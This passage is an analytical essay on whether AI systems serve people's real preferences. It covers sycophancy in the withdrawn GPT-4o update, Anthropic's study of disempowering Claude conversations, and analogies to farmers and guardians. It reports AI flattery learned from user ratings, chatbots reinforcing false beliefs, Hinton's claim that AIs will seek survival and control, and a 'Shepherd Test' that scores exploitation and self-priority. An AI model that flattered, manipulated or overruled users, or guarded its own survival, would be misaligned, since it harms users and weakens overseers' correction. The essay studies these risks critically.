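It is hard to know how much the advice should have changed. A man with chest pain who dislikes medical treatment may still need the same heart test as anyone else, and a model that dropped the test to please him would serve him badly. The experiment covered only two cases, and nobody checked the models' ratings of their own advice against a doctor's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since. The experiment is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence about current systems.

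The models' starting points may matter more than how far they moved. Given the same facts and no stated preference, GPT-5.2 recommended much more aggressive care than Claude or Gemini, by the models' own ratings. The gap may reflect different medical judgments or different assumptions about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. If it reflects different assumptions, the recommendation for a patient who doesn't state her wishes will depend on which model her clinic's software uses.

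In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, written with the physician Ogan Gurel, Weinstein (2026) describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure for her heart rhythm. Her doctors learnt by talking to her that she mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren, so medication and monitoring suited her better. Weinstein, a surgeon who also works for Microsoft, concludes that AI may have more medical knowledge than any doctor but has far less information about the patient.

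This is a fair complaint about the symptom checker, but it does not justify the "can't ever" in the title. The doctors had no special insight into the teacher's values either. They learned them by asking her, and a chatbot can ask the same question. Basu's results suggest that giving the answer enough weight is harder than asking for it.

Even a perfectly accurate medical AI might leave patients less free to refuse care. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that accurate predictions tend to become obligations to act. A healthy woman who learns that she has a raised risk of some disease may feel irresponsible if she declines monitoring. Her doctor is also under pressure, because he may look reckless if he overrules the AI, whereas if he follows it and things go badly, he can share the blame with the hospital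 and the manufacturer. De Melo-Martín offers no data on how often this happens, but the worry is plausible, and greater accuracy would make the problem worse.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Most AI systems that act on people's preferences infer them from behaviour rather than asking. A social media feed typically predicts what a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and shows more of it. This inference is reasonable only if people usually engage with what they value.

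Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruiting 806 American users over two weeks. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

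Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and its selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So on politics, at least, the algorithm was good at predicting what would hold people's attention but worse than a simple list of recent tweets at showing them what they said they wanted.

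These differences are modest, and a user could be wrong about what she wants to see. Someone who says she would rather not read angry political tweets may later be glad she knew about a scandal. But the result shows that an accurate model of someone's behaviour can be a poor model of their preferences, as with a dog that eagerly eats chocolate.

Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by their stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better. A hedonist might still be satisfied with the new feed, but someone who thinks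 it is good for people to understand their opponents would not be, even though it was based on what users said they wanted.

### The flattering model that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can also be misleading. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

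OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. He might give a thumbs-down to a frank answer that irritates him and a thumbs-up to an enthusiastic one that costs him his savings. A model trained on thousands of such ratings would learn to be enthusiastic, even though it could be as capable of judging business plans as a model that answers frankly. The off-switch game assumes that the human's approval roughly tracks what is good for her, but this training rewarded the model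 for winning approval in a way that weakened that connection.

Flattery can also harm other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became less willing to make up with the other person.

### A million and a half conversations

OpenAI noticed its problem because so many people complained. Quieter problems are harder to find, and researchers at Anthropic looked for some in the use of their own company's chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

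- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- the person's value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- the person's actions do not fit their values.

By this definition, losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS still goes where she wants. Deferring to somebody is not always disempowering either, since patients often do well to trust their doctors.

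The researchers could rarely tell what a person's values were from a transcript, so they mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe distortion of reality might be a chatbot confirming a user's belief that the government was stalking him. For actions, a severe case would be a user who handed over many decisions in different parts of her life. Some users, for instance, asked for every message in a courtship and received the exact words, the emojis and an instruction to wait three or four hours before sending.

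Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

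A programmer who asks for help usually knows what the program should do, is mostly asking how to make it do that, and can see whether the answer works. A woman who asks whether to leave her husband is partly asking what she should want, and she has no comparable way to check the answer.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720), users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), users had done something that did not fit their values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

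All these figures are approximate. The grading model was within one level of a human grader more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, and a model that rated moderate cases as mild would still be within one level. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because a user who regrets a message has little reason to return to the same chat and say so.

Sharma and colleagues' definition also reflects their view that values are personal and that everyone has to discover their own. A chatbot that substitutes its judgement for the user's may therefore disempower the user even if the aim is to help. Someone who believes in an objective list of goods could reply that a person with cruel values would be better off losing them. The researchers make an exception, close to soft paternalism, for people in acute crisis, whose safety they think should come before empowerment.

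### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated Claude's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it also gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average, presumably because they still held the belief.

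Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values. But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore may not show that people eventually recognize bad advice.

Nobody asked these users weeks later what they thought, so we don't know how many satisfied users changed their minds, or how many who regretted a message were eventually glad they had sent it. The researchers see a possible conflict between what users like in the short term and what is good for them in the long term. They also allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case handing over a decision might be what some of them want.

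Transcripts have further limits:

- **They do not show what would have happened otherwise.** As with guardianship, the people who rely most on help may have been worse off to begin with. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.
- **They do not separate good help from bad.** If a shy man asks Claude to write an apology to his brother and the two make up, the conversation may still count as having potential to disempower him.
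- **They make trends hard to explain.** The rate of such conversations among those that users rated rose during 2025, most sharply around June. New Claude models had appeared shortly before, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The team ran one experiment on the training process. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones Anthropic's preference model scored highest. The top-scoring answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random would be. So this model did not reward the behaviour, as the raw ratings might have, but it did little to discourage it.

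### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat people, but a model might not behave as they describe.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help.

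The test of what a person would endorse on reflection is a more modest version of the ideal adviser test, and it has some of the same difficulty. A lonely man who talks to Claude every night might endorse the habit now but reject it if he had more friends, and Claude has to guess which judgment counts.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on particular failures. It tells models not to flatter users or simply agree with them, and discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. A model can follow these rules without a general theory of what is good for people, but the rules will not help much when it is unclear what is good for a user and no listed failure applies.

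Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is mainly about control. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task, and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. This would prohibit a model from overriding people for their own good. But a model could obey every instruction and still give bad advice, for example by flattering the user.

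There is little evidence so far on how well any of these rules work. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it in training. Anthropic's conversations date from December 2025, a month before its constitution appeared, so they are not evidence of whether the constitution changed anything. OpenAI's case is more informative. Its Model Spec already included a sensible rule against sycophancy in February 2025, but the training rewarded something else, and two months later the company released the model it had to withdraw.

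### Trials of AI advice and support

Experiments that randomly assign people to use an AI can show how it affects them, which transcripts alone cannot. The clearest benefits come from trials where people already agree on the goal. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use a chatbot called Therabot or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the depressed people who used Therabot, significantly more than among those on the waiting list.

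Participants reported these symptoms themselves, so the result does not depend on someone else's view of how they should feel. Some of the improvement may have come from getting attention or expecting to get better, since people on a waiting list have neither. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, which users of an ordinary chatbot cannot count on.

In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health, gave some clinicians an AI system that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the system. Patients who saw those clinicians were not significantly more likely to say they felt better, an outcome that diagnostic scores don't measure. Many would have recovered anyway, so a real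 benefit could be hard to detect.

Results are less encouraging when people ask for advice about their lives in general. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss their health, careers or relationships with a chatbot. About three-quarters later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being showed no lasting improvement. A trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, which studied longer relationships with AI, also found no lasting psychological benefit.

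The difference may be partly in whether people know what they want. A depressed person nearly always wants the depression to lift, so a chatbot only has to help with that. A person wondering whether to change careers may not know what would count as success, and even if she worked it out, a questionnaire about general well-being might not measure it. A fairer trial would ask people beforehand what they hoped the advice would do for them, then ask months later whether it had done that and whether they still wanted that result.

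## Arguing from animals and wards to people under more capable AI

Trials of today's chatbots can't show how people would fare under an AI as far ahead of them as a farmer is of a hen. Some writers therefore argue by analogy from relationships that already exist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **Knowledge.** Humans are more capable than the animals they keep, and guardians are usually more capable than their wards, but they often misjudge what is good for those in their care.
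2. **Motive.** Even when they know what would be good for an animal or a ward, they often put something else first.
3. **Power.** The animal or ward can do little to stop them.
4. **Likeness.** A far more capable AI would stand to people roughly as people stand to animals and wards.
5. So such an AI may misjudge or neglect people too.

If a farmer knows that hens want litter but withholds it to save money, the failure is one of motive. The committee that recommended against hexagonal wire cared about hens but lacked knowledge. Neither failure would matter much if hens could choose their own floors, so the argument has to consider power as well as motive and knowledge.

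### A test modelled on shepherds

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use the analogy to propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats less capable agents. A shepherd looks after the flock, protects it from predators and sometimes kills some of the sheep. To pass, an AI must care for weaker agents, control them, use them for its own ends even when this greatly harms them, and give a moral justification for what it does.

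Their example is a household robot that earns rewards only for how well the home runs. It shares the home with a robot vacuum cleaner, a toy robot that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot might free the vacuum cleaner when it gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save energy. The formal version of the test scores four things from 0 to 1: use of the others, control over them, care that brings the robot no direct benefit, and the priority it gives to its own survival. The pass marks for use, control and survival are far above 0.5, while the one for care lies between two unspecified limits.

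According to the paper, an AI that passed would see and avoid the danger of "domesticating" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. The formula doesn't support this claim, because a robot that helped the others and never exploited them would fail, while one that treated them much as we treat sheep could pass. So the formula would be a poor basis for the safety certificates the paper suggests.

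The proposal is purely conceptual, and even a successful trial would show little about whether an AI can know what is good for a less capable mind, because a toy robot presumably has no well-being to misjudge. Letting an AI manage a henhouse and comparing its decisions with what the hens choose might be more informative.

### How a superintelligence might regard people

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) asks us to imagine that aliens who have seen all our broadcasts will reach Earth in 2040, and to consider how they would judge us. Van Belle suggests eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and rates his confidence in each.

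| Principle | What it could mean for people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treat inferiors as you hope your superiors will treat you | Good treatment | High |
| Protect beings that may be sentient | Some rights and protection | High |
| Keep other species in case something valuable is lost | Preservation | High |
| Finer moral distinctions come with more sentience | Judgement of individuals, not just humanity | High |
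| Morality varies more among higher minds | Some AIs kinder than any human, some crueller | High |
| Put your own kind first | People's needs come second | High |
| Morality grows with sentience | More compassion | Low |
| Favour your family | Special treatment for AI's creators | Low |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the ratings are subjective. We can also be highly confident in two principles without knowing which would take priority if they conflicted, as the first and the sixth probably would.

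The first principle relies on an AI treating us well in the hope that its successor will treat it well. But the successor might not care how its predecessor behaved, and an AI that designed its successor could make it friendly. People who expect a superintelligence already have the same reason to be kinder to hens, but most of them don't seem to have changed their diet because of it.

### Hinton's mothers and their critics

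The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, worries mainly about AI's motives and power. At a conference in August 2025, he argued that intelligent AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton expects attempts to keep such systems submissive to fail, because the systems could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

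The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", though he admits he doesn't know how. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

A baby is a useful counterexample to the pessimistic analogy because it is far less capable than its parents and usually does well. A pet cat may be another, since it can get its owner out of bed. But a new mother can love her baby and still not know why it is crying. An AI with maternal feelings toward people would be motivated to help them, but it would still have to find out what they need.

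Critics raise several different objections:

- **Dignity.** Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's framing is wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.
- **Partnership.** Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than instil human values in it.
- **Biology.** The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie agrees, and adds that a machine which only simulates caring might behave differently when its incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* accepts Thagard's conclusion but thinks that biochemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotion is often strategic and real care is not.
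- **The concept itself.** Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all.

The worry about changing incentives seems more important than the biological objection. The biological objection is strong if care has to be felt, but a baby mainly needs someone who will keep getting up at night, whatever that person feels. Hinton answers the worry about incentives by saying that most caring AI systems would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want us to die. He seems less sure that developers can build it in. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October he questioned whether they could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code. He also isn't relying on maternal care alone. Constantin's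 *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists the same month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a small version of the proposal in a simulated world. People there become thirsty, and a neural network can either bring them water, which may be poisoned, within two steps or earn a reward by doing a task of its own. One way to make the network account for people's interests is to multiply the reward for each action by a score for how acceptable the action is to the other person, but a large enough reward can outweigh a low score. If ignoring someone's thirst scores 0.2 and earns 100, it is worth 20, while a harmless action that scores 1 and earns 10 is worth only 10. Balogh instead uses a veto that rules out the harmful action, however much it earns, whenever an acceptable one is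 available. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

Balogh also proves that a network whose objective and inputs ignore what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes we label harmful. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside that objective. The experiment supports the idea that care can persist as the reward for selfishness grows, at least while the veto stays in place. Balogh has no general result on whether a network would keep the veto. The designers decided in advance that clean water helps and poison harms, so the network never had to learn what was good for anyone.

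### What people can do that hens cannot

A person can tell an AI what she wants, argue with it and change her mind, which makes her wishes much easier to understand than a hen's. But many wards can speak too, and relatives sometimes redirect their choices anyway, so speech protects people only if whoever decides for them has to respond to it.

AI also learns from an enormous record of human life, including diaries, medical research and complaints to landlords, whereas animals have left no written accounts of their lives. A very capable AI therefore seems unlikely to misunderstand what people generally want as badly as people have misunderstood animals. The record is less useful for judging an individual. Digital twins given more than 500 of a person's answers still predicted only weakly how that person would differ from others. The record also contains people's mistakes, such as their exaggerated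 fear of life on dialysis.

Unlike hens, which had no part in designing farmers, people shape the aims of AI. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that developers should build in human values from early in training, through a carefully ordered set of experiences like a child's, rather than add them at the end. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also compares humans to parents, but recommends that they gradually reduce alignment as the AI matures. If the early lessons had failed, people would then be giving up control when they most needed it.

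This influence is an advantage, but people can use it badly. OpenAI unintentionally trained a model to flatter its users. A few companies also decide what aims AIs are given, so most users have no more say in them than a ward has in the choice of guardian.

### Where people may be worse off than hens

A hen in a preference test stands on both the wire and the litter, but someone who asks an AI about an operation or a pension often chooses between descriptions the AI has written. If a description leaves out what she would have minded most, she will approve the wrong option, and the AI will treat her approval as evidence that the option was right. "The Off-Switch Game" recommends that a robot wait for a human's decision because the human has information the robot lacks. If everything she knows about the action came from the robot, most of the benefit of waiting disappears.

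An AI might also change what a person wants. Humans have done this to animals by breeding them, which takes generations, but an AI that talked to someone every day might do it within a year. Her later satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the AI had served her well. She would be safer if she wrote down what she wanted before the conversations began, and also consulted friends, doctors and a rival company's AI. These precautions are possible now, but they would be less useful if everyone she consulted relied on the same system.

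So the differences weaken the claim about knowledge as long as people keep other sources of information. They weaken the claim about power less, and an AI that could change people's wants would have a power over them that most guardians lack.

### Does intelligence bring good motives?

Hinton said in September 2026 that AI systems' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not our well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Greater intelligence might correct this if intelligent minds tend to be morally good. Dung discusses one piece of evidence for that view, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This evidence is weak because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had to flee regardless of their moral insight.

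Dung argues that even a superintelligence able to revise its goals would usually have no reason to make them moral. A footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to become someone who would rather play for the other side. An AI that wants only paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to care about people. Dung admits that this is mainly a reply to critics, and it doesn't settle how hard it would be to give an AI good goals from the start. The same reasoning gives Hinton some support, because an AI that already cared about people would have a reason to keep caring.

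Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip counts when no paper is left.
2. The AI must therefore learn what its goal is, by looking for the interpretation that best fits everything else it believes and wants.
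3. A coherent plan has to fit the goals of its future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so the AI will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. The same reasoning runs backwards to the people who designed it, and from them to everyone else.
5. Looking for a coherent set of goals that takes account of everyone's goals is, more or less, ethical reasoning.

The main disagreement with Dung is over whether the AI starts with a definite final goal. Dung's argument applies if it does, but an AI whose goal is still vague has something to reason about. Petersen's first two steps are plausible, but the fourth seems too quick, because an AI might study its designers' purposes to decide what counts as a paperclip without adopting any of their other purposes.

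Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at only about 30 per cent, and he accepts that his argument may fail for an AI with a simple goal. Even an ethical AI might not serve a particular person's interests, because it would weigh her good against everyone else's, possibly including that of billions of farm animals.

### Being overruled for your own good

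An AI that cared about people and understood them might still overrule them, as mothers routinely overrule babies. The simple model of deference described earlier strengthens this worry, because under it a person keeps a decision only while she is wrong less often than the AI. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be wrong less than once in a hundred. As the AI improves, she keeps fewer decisions under this model, even though she is no worse at making them.

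Caution about grave harm protects her choices a little. If a bad action would do ten times as much harm as a good one would do good, the limit for the 99 per cent machine rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The designers would have to give weight to choosing for oneself, or treat her refusal as binding, to protect her choices more firmly.

One reply is that we would welcome some overruling. Most of us would be glad if a robot pulled us out of the path of a car without asking. But welcome interference often doesn't overrule anybody. A gambler who asks an AI to block betting sites has consented to the block. Someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge usually needs only a warning. A more capable AI should be better than a passer-by at giving one in time, so it would have fewer excuses than we do for using force.

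The remaining cases are emergencies, people who cannot understand the danger, and people who understand it and still refuse. Arneson would sometimes allow interference even with the last group. That seems right for seat belts, but it is riskier as a rule for an AI that advises millions of people. A doctor who wrongly overrules a patient harms one person, while the AI could make the same mistake with all of them, and they might even thank it for the mistake if it had also changed what they wanted.

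### How much weight the analogy can bear

The analogy works well as a counterexample. Anyone who thinks that greater intelligence guarantees good care has to explain battery cages.

The argument from animals is much weaker as a forecast, and it cannot support a figure such as the 10 to 20 per cent chance that Hinton has given for AI wiping out humanity. Humans are the only species we know of with this much power over others, and they treat other animals inconsistently. The same family may pay for a dog's surgery and eat pork. The gap in intelligence cannot explain the difference, since pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs. Law, custom and what people want from each animal explain more. To predict how an AI would treat people, we would need to know what it wanted from them and who could stop it, and we can't learn either from how humans treat animals.
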